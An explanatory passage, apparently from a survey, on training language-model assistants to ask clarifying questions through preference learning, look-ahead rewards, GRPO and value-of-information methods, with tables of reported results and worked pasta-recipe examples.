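- The likelihood method let the simulated users respond and then measured how probable their expected answers had become, much as STaR-GATE does.
- The match method let them respond and then counted how many received the right answer, as in the World Cup example.

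Each ranking supplied pairs of better and worse questions for DPO. In all four versions (imitation alone and the three rankings), the assistant always asked exactly one question, so the tie rule never applied. The same separate model wrote the final answers for all versions, so differences in the results come from the questions.

The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the assistant's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers that it finds. An answer counts only if the assistant gives it to the user who wanted it.

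| How the assistant learned | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer without asking | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitating questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Imitation, then reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Imitation, then likelihood | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Imitation, then answer match | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Answer match did best with all three models, beating the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model helped Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. This result shows that a judge has trouble telling a useful question from a useless one when it can't see the user's response. It isn't evidence that the reward model prefers answers to questions, because the model only had to choose among questions.

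The advantage of match over likelihood is less certain, at 5.6 points with Llama 2 but only 0.6 with Llama 3. Both methods look ahead to the user's response, so most of the benefit with Llama 3 seems to come from looking ahead rather than from how what follows is scored. Match also needs a short answer that a program can check, whereas likelihood works with any reference text.

Asking also helped on the 788 test questions that have only one accepted answer, which is suspicious because there should be nothing to clarify. With Llama 2, the score on these questions rose from 25.4 without asking to 38.3 with the match method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. Another likely reason is that the simulated user knows the answer and can give hints. If someone asks who wrote a certain song and the assistant replies, "Do you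 mean the British songwriter?", a "yes" gives part of the answer away. Hints affect the comparison between the four versions less, because all four questioned the same kind of simulated user, but training on matches could also teach an assistant to ask questions that draw out hints.

Using a separate model for final answers is another simplification. When the researchers merged it with the questioner by averaging what the two had learned, the match method's scores fell to 28.7, 34.6 and 31.4. A single assistant that both asks and answers would therefore keep much, but not all, of the gain.

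### Ambiguous to whom?

The questions for the imitation stage came from two sets of equal size. Comparing the sets bears on whether a model should learn to resolve the uncertainty people identify or its own. For one set, human annotators had identified the different answers a request could have. For the other, Llama 2 answered each request 20 times, and the researchers treated its different answers as the possible interpretations. They kept a request only if at least one of these answers matched a human-recorded answer. For both sets, GPT-4 then wrote a question to distinguish between the answers.

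After further training with the match method, the model-identified set gave better results than the human-identified one, by 2.4 points with Llama 2, 1.5 with Llama 3 and 0.6 with Gemma. This is a little surprising, because the test used answers that people had identified, but it fits Testoni and Fernández's finding that a model's own uncertainty is a better guide to when to ask. The gain was largest for Llama 2, whose answers had defined the set, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that each model should train on its own uncertainties. The differences for the other two models are too small to conclude much from. Using both sets gave the best results but also doubled the number of examples.

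Double-turn preferences allow for only one question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give every question in a conversation its own credit. As in STaR-GATE, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer. A question's credit is how much adding the user's response to the copy's input raises the answer's log-probability.

When the rugby fan names the sport, the probability of "South Africa" might rise from ⅓ to 1, which gives a credit of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Saying "the winner, please" leaves the probability unchanged and gives a credit of zero. Because the copy is frozen, the same exchange gets the same credit throughout the assistant's training. On three question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter assistant trained with this credit and a separate reward for deciding when to ask did better than the strongest earlier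 method, which used a larger model.

### Scoring a reply by its possible futures

Many tasks don't end in a name that a program can check. Someone who wants help with an essay may have to settle its tone, length and argument over several turns, and drafts come in between. For such tasks, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define a look-ahead reward, which they call a multiturn-aware reward. At turn $t$, the assistant has seen the conversation $o_t$ and is considering the reply $a_t$. A simulated user with the hidden intent $z$ and a copy of the assistant continue the conversation several times. Write $f$ for one such continuation. The reward for the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations:

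$$M(a_t \mid o_t, z) = \mathbb{E}_f\,[R(o_t, a_t, f; z)].$$

The score of a conversation $o$ has three parts:

$$R(o; z) = S(o, z) - \min(\lambda\, n(o), 1) + J(o).$$

The first part, $S$, measures success at the task by comparing the final document, program or solution with a reference that fits the intent. The second is a length penalty of $\lambda$ for each of the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. The third, $J$, is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive and engaging the conversation was.

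Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computing, so Wu and colleagues simulate at most $w$ further turns. With $w = 0$, the formula scores the conversation as it stands after the reply, which is the same as single-reply rating.

The pasta example shows what the window changes. Suppose a recipe takes 300 tokens, a question takes 10, and each token lowers the score by 0.001. A user who gets the wrong recipe complains and then receives the right one. The example ignores the judge's mark and the user's words.

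| | Recipe first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 0 | 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 |
| Window of 1 | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 | 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 |

If the reward doesn't look ahead, opening with a recipe scores higher than opening with a question. When the reward includes one further turn, both openings lead to the right recipe every time, so the success term is the same for both. The question then scores higher because guessing a recipe would make half the users read two. If the wrong recipe were only a few words long, guessing and then correcting would score higher, so looking ahead doesn't inherently favour questions.

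Comparing two replies to the same conversation also shows what each reply contributed, because everything before them is identical. STaR-GATE's selection can't separate the questions this way, since it scores a finished conversation and trains on all the questions in it alike. Comparing replies requires a lot of simulation, however. With four possible replies, three continuations of each and a window of two, the simulated user and the assistant must write 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 messages to train a single turn.

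The reward also depends on the assistant that writes the continuations. Wu and colleagues first used the reward to generate a fixed set of conversations and trained the assistant on them. They then trained it online, where the current version of the assistant takes part in the simulations and the rewards change as it improves.

### Two replies to a programmer

In one of their examples, a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a standard toolkit for processing language. The untrained assistant immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user asked for. The simulated user objects later, but the final program still fails because of the missing words. The trained assistant first asks how the user wants the text split, how the function should handle errors,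 and whether the toolkit is installed, and its final program passes every test.

Wu and colleagues scored the two first replies in several ways:

- A judge of the immediate reply's helpfulness preferred the presumptuous program, which looked more complete.
- Task success alone gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the questions contained no program.
- All three parts of the score without look-ahead slightly favoured the questions, because they were short and engaging.
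- The look-ahead reward favoured the questions by a wide margin, especially with windows of two and three turns.

Only one of the single-reply scores was higher for the wrong program than for the questions. Task success did not distinguish the replies, and the combined score favored the questions because of their manner, before anyone knew whether the answers would be useful. With look-ahead, the questions were rewarded because they led to a correct program. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it shows how the rewards differ.

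### Documents, code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In the first, the user wanted a document like an existing online article, and the score was the finished document's overlap with that article (BLEU, scaled from 0 to 100). The second used programming problems, and the score was the share of final programs that passed their tests. The third used difficult math competition problems. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the untrained model to ask for clarification.

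The table shows the two versions trained online, one with DPO and the other with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. A language model rated interactivity, again from 0 to 100.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Code: passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
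| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 78 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 41 | 52 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 52 | 60 |

Both trained versions did better than the prompted model on every measure. Wu and colleagues report that online DPO had average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity across the three tasks. In absolute terms, task performance rose by 1.8 points for documents, 2 for code and 4 for mathematics. The conversations also became shorter. In mathematics, the assistant wrote about 2,370 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,900 for the prompted model and 3,400 for the untrained one. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which helps explain the difference.

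The rise in interactivity is much weaker evidence than the rise in task performance, because the training reward directly rewards interactivity. An assistant trained to score well with one language model judge will probably score well with another, whether or not its questions are useful. Wu and colleagues also collected ratings from people, which avoid this circularity. A more interactive assistant can also do worse at the task. On documents and code, the version trained with online DPO was clearly more interactive than the one trained with PPO, but the PPO version produced better documents and programs.

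Their comparison of windows is the most direct test of rewarding later outcomes. On the document task, they trained versions with windows of one, two and three turns, and three others with immediate rewards. One of these three used the same three-part score with a window of zero, so it was also rewarded for interactivity and brevity. The versions with windows of one or more turns did better on overlap with the article, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally helped. The interactivity term can't explain the advantage over the zero-window version, since the score included it in both cases.

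The researchers chose a window of two because a third turn required more computation without enough further benefit. A short window can still undervalue questions whose benefit comes later. If an essay depends on four separate decisions and the assistant asks about them one by one before writing anything, a window of two ends before the first draft, so the success term gives the first question no reward. The assistant can avoid this by asking about several things at once or by writing a draft early, and a short window encourages both.

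## What does reinforcement learning over whole conversations add?

A look-ahead reward compares replies by simulating a turn or two after each one. Researchers can also run each conversation to its end, score it once, and train on everything the assistant said in it. The assistant then practises every step, from deciding whether to ask a question to using the answer. In STaR-GATE, the assistant didn't practise deciding whether to ask, because the prompt told it to ask on every turn.

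### Eight conversations about one dinner

Most recent systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One step of training works like this:

1. A program picks a request and a hidden intent.
2. The current assistant holds several separate conversations, often eight, with a simulated user who has that intent.
3. A scorer gives each finished conversation a reward $R_i$.
4. The program compares each reward with the rest of its group, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
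5. Training makes the assistant's messages in conversation $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This is the policy gradient with the group's average as the baseline. As in STaR-GATE, the assistant doesn't learn to write the user's messages.

Suppose the simulated user is vegetarian. Two of the eight conversations start with a question about diet and score 0.9 each. The other six start with a recipe, three of them vegetarian (1 point each) and three with meat (0 points). The average is 0.6, so the questions are 0.3 above it, the vegetarian recipes 0.4 above and the meat recipes 0.6 below. In this group, training reinforces a recipe that happens to suit the user more than it reinforces a question. In a matching group with a meat eater, the recipe scores swap, and the vegetarian recipes are 0.6 below the average. Adding the differences from both groups gives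 +0.6 for the question and −0.2 for each kind of recipe (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). A method that kept only the best conversation from each group would keep a recipe that happened to suit the user both times.

The assistant also practices in situations that its own messages create. Luo and colleagues trained their research assistant once by imitation and once with GRPO, using the same two-stage procedure. Imitation produced better questions when the assistant continued stored dialogues, but GRPO produced better questions in live conversations with the simulated user, and the research reports that followed were also better.

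### Conversations that never took place

Training on live conversations requires a second model to answer every message. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, avoided this by having GPT-3.5 write both sides of the conversation in advance. GPT-3.5 first invented people, such as an indecisive traveller, and then wrote a complete dialogue between each person and a travel agent. The prompt specified whether the agent would succeed.

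The invented people often described themselves fully without being asked, leaving the agent nothing to find out. GPT-3.5 therefore revised each dialogue so that the person revealed their situation gradually and their mood at the end matched the outcome.

A much smaller model, GPT-2, learned from these dialogues by offline reinforcement learning, which works on a fixed set of conversations. The method estimates two quantities. $V(s)$ is the success to expect from conversation $s$ as it stands, and $Q(s,a)$ is the success to expect if the agent now writes $a$. The agent then follows an adjusted version of the ordinary language model:

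$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{LM}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

The reward comes only at the end of a dialogue, but it also affects the value estimates for earlier turns, because $Q(s,a)$ depends on the value of the conversation that $a$ leads to. A good question in a failed dialogue can therefore get a high value if similar conversations went on to succeed.

To compare reinforcement learning with imitation, the researchers posed as difficult users, such as a student who overestimates what they know or a traveller who dislikes the first suggestion. Twelve people read the dialogues and rated the agents from 1 to 5.

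| | Imitating all dialogues | Imitating successful ones | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching: doing the task | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Teaching: asking useful questions | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Travel: doing the task | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Travel: asking useful questions | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

In one teaching dialogue, the student says they didn't understand the explanation. The imitator rephrases it, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning asks what the student already knows. In the travel task, the reinforcement learning agent's questions were hardly better than the imitators', and its advantage came from responses such as offering a cheaper option when the traveller worried about the price. Hong and colleagues chose these situations because the imagined dialogues didn't cover them, and they expected the methods to perform about equally well with ordinary users. The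 table is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning helps an agent recover when a conversation goes badly, and weaker evidence that it improves questions in general.

The same twelve people talked to the trained agent and to GPT-3.5 prompted to gather information. They rated the trained agent's questions 4.0 in both tasks, against 3.3 (teaching) and 2.9 (travel) for GPT-3.5, which tended to send a questionnaire. With 50 simulated travellers, the trained agent's first suggestion was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. By the end of the conversation, the trained agent was right 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Hong and colleagues point out that the simulated travellers had a favourite activity in their prompt and said fairly directly what they liked.

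### When there is nothing to reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the assistant already does now and then. If it asks a question in 1% of conversations, the chance that a group of eight contains no question at all is

$$0.99^8 \approx 0.92.$$

When no response in a group asks a question, training can make the model favor some recipes over others but can't teach it anything about asking. With 64 requests per training step, about five groups would contain a question. If those questions happen to be about the large pot, training makes asking even rarer.

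A prompt can help a lot here. The 27-billion-parameter model that asked on 1.6% of vague requests would ask no questions in 88% of groups of eight. With the prompt that raised its rate to 38.4%, that share would fall to 2%.

The other common remedy is a cold start, a short round of imitation before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) built a dataset for this purpose, with examples of a model interrupting its reasoning to ask the user something. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in practice environments that include planning a trip and guessing what the user is thinking of. Progress levelled off early without the initial imitation, which they call critical.

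Training the model to imitate example dialogues before reinforcement learning isn't always necessary. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) skipped this step and still got large improvements, probably because its starting models already asked some useful questions. Imitation also isn't always enough. Li and colleagues first trained their assistant to imitate dialogues that contained clarifying questions, but it then asked none on the test questions. After reinforcement learning, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its F1 score for answers rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

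Their reward included a bonus of 0.3 for asking for clarification when the user's question was ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask then or for asking when the question was clear. Removing the bonus and penalties sharply reduced how often the trained assistant asked for clarification on ambiguous questions. However, the penalty for not asking has no effect if every conversation in a group answers an ambiguous question immediately, because they all lose the same 0.3 and the comparison within the group cancels it. Presumably, random sampling during training occasionally produced a conversation that did ask, which then earned 0.6 more from the bonus and penalty than the rest of its group.

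An assistant can also ask good questions and still learn nothing if it fails at the task every time, because every $A_i$ is zero when all conversations in a group have the same outcome. Early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, Kong and colleagues found that this happened in 38% of groups on one benchmark, 31% on another and 76% on a third, which consists of long customer-service tasks.

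### Which message earned the point?

GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same credit. Suppose the pasta assistant asks about the pot, then about the diet, and then writes the right recipe. The conversation scores 0.8, and if the others in its group averaged 0.5, GRPO reinforces the pot question as much as the diet question. The difference in the questions' value shows up only over many groups, because asking only about the pot averages 0.4 and asking only about the diet scores 0.9. Longer conversations contain more messages to tell apart, so they need more samples.

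Training can also discourage a good question, for example when the assistant asks about the diet and then botches the recipe. Kong and colleagues call this an honourable failure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a single score per conversation as simple and robust but slow to credit early steps that mattered.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task shows how this can hurt performance. On conversations that needed several questions, GRPO and ArCHer, which also learns to estimate the value of individual messages, both did worse than imitating the expert program. The only reinforcement learning method that matched imitation was their own, BACE, which uses a separate component to choose between asking and answering. Reinforcement learning may add nothing when a program can demonstrate good questions without looking at the hidden intent,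 but few tasks come with such a program.

An obvious fix, giving each message its own reward, can also fail. When Qian and colleagues used the raw reward from each turn, training quickly collapsed, which they attributed to how rarely a turn earned any reward. Another possible reason is that their method subtracts the group's average conversation score from each turn's reward. A clarifying question earns nothing on its own turn, so it would score below average even in a successful conversation.

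They got further by changing the score of the whole conversation so that early progress counts for more:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. In their experiments, the choice of conversation score consistently mattered more than the way they divided credit among the turns.

### Paying for each question

In a writing task, the outcome is a long text, and a score for that text gives little information about any one question. Huang and colleagues instead reward each question as soon as the assistant asks it. They decided against scoring the text because useful questions are rare early in training and the checklist for a good text is never complete. To set the reward, the simulated user lists the hidden sentences it would need to answer the question. The reward is 1 if the list contains at least one sentence and 0 otherwise.

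The tasks came from 266 professionals in 25 fields, with the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished text hidden from the questioner. The questioner could ask up to five questions, and GPT-4o then wrote the text in every condition, so the differences come from the questions. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the questioner, reinforcement learning raised the share of requirements met from 50% to 65%, whereas imitation had slightly lowered it. The gain was large in the humanities (45% to 71%) and small in technology (48% to 53%). During training, the reward stayed near zero for the first ten steps, then climbed to between 0.7 and 0.8 by about step 35.

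Three annotators also compared its questions with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained assistant's in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. However, they were told to judge how inspiring a question would be in a brainstorming session, rather than how well it would reveal what the user wants.

For a teacher who wants a maths plan, one of the trained assistant's questions begins, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which sounds like something the teacher would ask the assistant. The simulated user can answer because it has the recommended procedure, so the question earns full marks, but a real teacher may have come to the assistant for that advice. As defined, the reward also credits the assistant again for eliciting a sentence that the user has already given.

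IntentRL deals with repetition explicitly. Luo and colleagues expanded 50 research tasks into 371 sequences of hidden intents and had a language model write them out as dialogues with 2,347 turns. The reward for a question $x$ is

$$R(x) = 2 \max_i \text{sim}(x, i) + f(x),$$

where sim measures how similar in meaning the question is to an intent $i$ that should come up next. The term $f$ is 1 for a single question, ½ for two at once and 0 for more. In the first stage, the assistant practises on the stored dialogues. The second stage adds dialogues with the simulated user, where a first repetition replaces the similarity term with −4. That is more than the best possible question can earn. No part of the reward depends on the final report.

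On 50 new tasks, 36% of the assistant's questions matched a hidden intent, and together they covered 27% of the intents. The best competing method reached 21% and 18%. Without the penalties, the assistant scored just as well on stored dialogues, but in live conversations only 13% of its questions matched an intent.

The researchers then passed the answers to existing research systems and had the resulting reports graded. Reports from Qwen's system scored 39.4 overall without questions, 40.7 with the system's own questions and 43.7 with IntentRL's. Reports from OpenAI's system scored 36.6, 40.3 and 44.9, respectively.

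IntentRL was compared with CollabLLM, which learned from look-ahead rewards. CollabLLM's questions covered 13% of the intents, less than half as many as IntentRL's, yet its reports scored only two to five points lower. On a second benchmark the two scored about the same, and CollabLLM's reports were slightly better with two of the four research systems. Counting the intents covered therefore exaggerates how much the questions improve the reports. The first benchmark also favours IntentRL, because some of the intents IntentRL learned to ask about came from that benchmark's grading rubrics.

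### Learning from the user's next message

A user's reply, such as "Yes, that fixed it" or "What do you mean?", often shows whether the previous message was good. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) turn these reactions into a reward for customer-service agents that talk to a user and operate tools.

When the simulated user writes a message, it also produces a private label for what it is doing. Confirming, ending the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1, and a vague reply as 0. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counts as −1. The method compares each label with those at the same point in the other conversations of the group, which gives a local credit $A^{\text{react}}_{i,t}$. It adds half of this to the usual credit for the outcome:

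$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\, A^{\text{react}}_{i,t}.$$

The comparison with outcome-only training is unusually well controlled because both versions used the same starting model, simulated user and training tasks (flight bookings and online shopping). Averaged over nine test sets and three training runs, success rose from 34.7% under outcome-only training to 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. In a single-run check with the smaller model, the advantage disappeared when the researchers shifted the reactions by one turn or randomised them, so the benefit depends on matching each reaction to the message that prompted it.

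Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two test sets about telephone and internet faults. On one, success rose from 26% to 84%. Averaged over the other seven test sets, the gain was about 0.4 points (2.7 for the smaller model). Zhao and colleagues explain that users in the fault tasks carry out repairs on their own devices, so they can report in their next message whether an instruction worked. A flight customer can't see whether the agent changed the booking correctly, so their reaction is less informative.

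When a simulated user changes its mind, the labels lower the agent's credit even if the agent did nothing to cause the change. They also count an answer to "Do you own a large pot?" as requested information, so it earns +1 even though the recipe doesn't depend on it. Real users don't label their messages, so outside a simulation another model would have to infer the labels from the text.

### Which questions does each reward favour?

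Kong and colleagues tie the reward more closely to what the assistant does with an answer. Their method takes the assistant's next message, $a_{t+1}$, and measures how much more likely the user's reply $u_{t+1}$ made it:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\big[\log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, u_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the length of the next message, and $\varnothing$ is a placeholder meaning that no information was found. If the user says they are vegetarian, the vegetarian recipe becomes much more likely and the question is rewarded, but if they say they own a large pot, the recipe stays as likely as before and the question gets no reward. The question reward works even when every conversation in a group fails, and the method weights it more heavily when the outcomes in a group are alike.

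They also prove that an assistant can't succeed without such information. To identify one of $M$ equally likely intents with probability $1-\delta$, it needs replies that influence its behaviour by at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\delta$. For ten pasta dishes and 90% success, that is about 2.5 bits. The information is necessary but not sufficient, as their experiments also show. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.267 across the benchmarks before training, 0.312 when trained on the question reward alone, and 0.455 when trained on both rewards. The best of the earlier training methods they tested, which relied on task rewards, reached 0.410. The combined version also began to improve earlier in training.

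A user's answer can change the assistant's next message without improving it. Suppose the pasta assistant asks, "Shall I write it as a table or a list?" The answer changes almost every line of the recipe, but the assistant still has to guess the diet. The table shows how three question-level rewards apply to this case, assuming that the simulated user's hidden text covers diet, pot and layout, and that the score depends only on the diet.

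| Question | Huang and colleagues: the answer uses hidden text | Kong and colleagues: the answer changes the next message | Li and colleagues: the answer makes the right result likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you vegetarian?" | pays | pays | pays |
| The same question again | pays | pays nothing | pays nothing |
| "Do you own a large pot?" | pays | pays nothing | pays nothing |
| "A table or a list?" | pays | pays | pays nothing |

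Li and colleagues' reward is the hardest to earn with a useless question, but it requires a known right answer for every training example.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, so it doesn't penalize useless questions along the way. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They rewrote precise requests as vague ones and gave the precise versions to a simulated user. There were two types of task: finding the functions in a program that need changing to fix a fault, and answering difficult questions by searching a collection of documents.

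Their reward is the sum of three parts. The first rewards success at the task. The second depends on how much effort each question demands of the user. The assistant gains 0.05 if the user can answer all of its questions from the precise request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do research, such as reading the code. The third rewards the assistant for following the user's preferences about the interaction, such as the format of messages.

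The table shows results for a 36-billion-parameter model on vague requests. A conversation counts as low-effort if every question was easy for the user to answer, but not if the assistant got the task wrong without asking anything.

| | Functions found (F1) | Low-effort conversations (functions task) | Search questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2% |
| Trained on success alone | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5% |
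| Trained on all three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6% |

Training on success alone produced nearly all of the improvement in task performance. The other two parts of the reward mainly changed what the assistant asked of the user. With all three parts, the assistant went from asking an average of 0.5 questions per conversation in the functions task to 1.2, most of them easy to answer. Questions the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then rarer. Without the effort term in the reward, they kept increasing, and so did questions that required the user to do research. Sun and colleagues describe that assistant as lazy because it gave the user work it could have done itself.

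## How does a model learn when not to ask?

An assistant rewarded for good questions can end up asking too many. *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, checks for three kinds of over-asking: repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, and asking several questions that barely improve the result. The first two are plainly mistakes. Whether any other question is worth asking depends on how much the answer improves the result and how much effort the user must spend on it.

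### What a question is worth

Decision theory has a standard way to compare the two, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language models. The value of a question is the expected result after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best immediate reply, minus the cost of asking. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ and cost $c$,

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a,z) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a,z)] \;-\; c,$$

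where $R(a,z)$ is the score of the final reply $a$ for a user with intent $z$. The assistant asks the question with the highest value. When no question has a positive value, it stops asking and replies.

In the pasta example, let $p$ be the share of users who want the more common recipe. The best immediate reply is that recipe, which scores $p$ on average. Asking first always leads to the right recipe and scores 0.9. Asking therefore changes the average score by $0.9 - p$, which is a gain only if $p$ is below 0.9. If 95% of users want meat, for example, asking lowers the average score by 0.05.

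Some users ignore questions. Suppose only half of them answer, and the assistant writes the commoner recipe for the rest. Asking then scores ½ × 1 + ½ × $p$ − 0.1, which is more than $p$ only if $p$ is below 0.8. In general, if a share $r$ of users answer, asking pays only if

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{r}.$$

If one user in five answers, this limit falls to 0.5, and asking no longer pays even with an even split.

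Higher stakes raise the limit. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, identifying an animal is worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease is worth 10. If the right recipe were worth 10 points and each question still deducted 0.1, asking would be worthwhile up to $p = 0.99$. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" therefore suits only one level of stakes. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate how likely each intent and each answer is, then calculate the value of several candidate questions. Across guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It values each question without considering later ones, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with a later one.

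Information gain doesn't determine when an assistant should stop asking questions. If 95% of users want meat, the diet question still yields about 0.29 bits, but asking it lowers the score. *CLEAT* (2026) distinguishes information gain from a question's value, and adds that the value depends on what the assistant does with the answer. Suppose the assistant writes the wrong recipe one time in five after learning the user's diet. Asking then scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it improves the score only if $p$ is below 0.7. *CLEAT* therefore compares the same assistant's performance with and without the question, and trains a separate controller to predict the difference.

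Asking also helps less when users can easily correct a wrong reply. If 70% of users want meat and reading a wrong recipe lowers the score by $w$, guessing and then correcting scores $1 - 0.3w$. Asking first is better only if $w$ is above one third, whereas with an even split the threshold is 0.2. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that weighs the value of each question as it works and accounts for the fact that asking isn't always efficient when corrections are easy. In a household planning task, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, with about a fifth as many questions and no training.

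### How the simulated user sets the asking rate

Most trained assistants learn which replies got higher rewards in training rather than calculating any of this, so the simulated user determines the values of $p$, $r$ and $c$ that they adapt to. If the simulated user always answers but real users answer only half the time, the assistant will learn to ask whenever $p$ is below 0.9, though it should ask only when $p$ is below 0.8. If training doesn't penalize questions, it will learn to ask whenever there is any doubt.

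What the model learns also depends on the mix of training requests. Suppose some requests ask only for a pasta recipe and come from users who are evenly split by diet, while the other requests state the diet. The table gives the average score for each of three strategies.

| Share of vague requests | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only if the request is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
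| 50% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 16% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If every training request is vague, an assistant that always asks a question scores the same as one that first checks whether the request is already clear. Training then doesn't reward checking, so the assistant may later ask someone who requested a vegetarian recipe whether they eat meat. If only 16% of the requests are vague, never asking scores higher than always asking, so an assistant that hasn't yet learned to tell vague requests from clear ones could stop asking altogether.

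The share of ambiguous questions varies just as widely in real collections. In the three that Li and colleagues used, it was 16%, 22% and 79%. In the first, their trained assistant asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and only 26% of the clear ones. But clear questions were so much more common that they still accounted for roughly three-fifths of its requests for clarification.

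Their bonus and penalties for asking may have contributed to this. Asking instead of answering gains 0.6 on an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 on a clear one. Taken alone, these terms favor asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. If the assistant also received 0.3 for answering a clear question directly, the threshold would be one half.

The trained assistant was still much more selective than the same base model with a prompt that let it choose whether to ask. The prompted model asked on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. When a different prompt made it ask every time, its answer F1 score was 0.18, compared with 0.31 when it answered without asking. Needless questions can therefore make answers worse as well as waste the user's time.

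Training can also produce an assistant that stops asking too soon. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task, only about 9% of the practice conversations in the reinforcement learning stage needed more than one question. In one of five runs with GRPO, the assistant stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 conversations. By the end of training, it named an item after a single question in 84% of the test conversations that needed at least two.

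This habit lowered the score, because a guess between two remaining items scores 0 on average, and asking one more question first would raise that to 0.9. But it affected so few conversations that the average reward fell only to 0.881, from 0.938 for the imitation-trained starting model. The rarity of these conversations may partly explain the habit, although the other four runs used the same data. With BACE, the paper's own method, the assistant followed the right rule for this question penalty in over 99% of its decisions: it kept asking as long as more than one item remained.

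### A model that can ask or answer

Zhang and colleagues trained some assistants that always asked a clarifying question and one that could choose to answer directly instead. To train the one that could choose, they added a direct answer to the candidate questions they compared for each request.

The table shows F1 scores, with the average number of assistant turns in brackets. An average of 1.56 turns means the assistant asked a question 56% of the time.

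| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 (1) | 24.8 (1) | 21.1 (1) |
| Chooses, after imitation only | 21.3 (1.12) | 28.2 (1.40) | 20.3 (1.43) |
| Chooses, after preference training | 24.3 (1.56) | 29.1 (1.57) | 24.6 (1.61) |
| Always asks | 32.8 (2) | 36.5 (2) | 33.9 (2) |

Preference training made the assistant ask more often and improved its answers with all three models. But the Llama 2 version asked 56% as many questions as the one that always asks, and got only 27% of the improvement. Choosing at random between the two specialised models would probably have improved the answers more, which suggests that the combined model was worse at asking, at answering, or at both.

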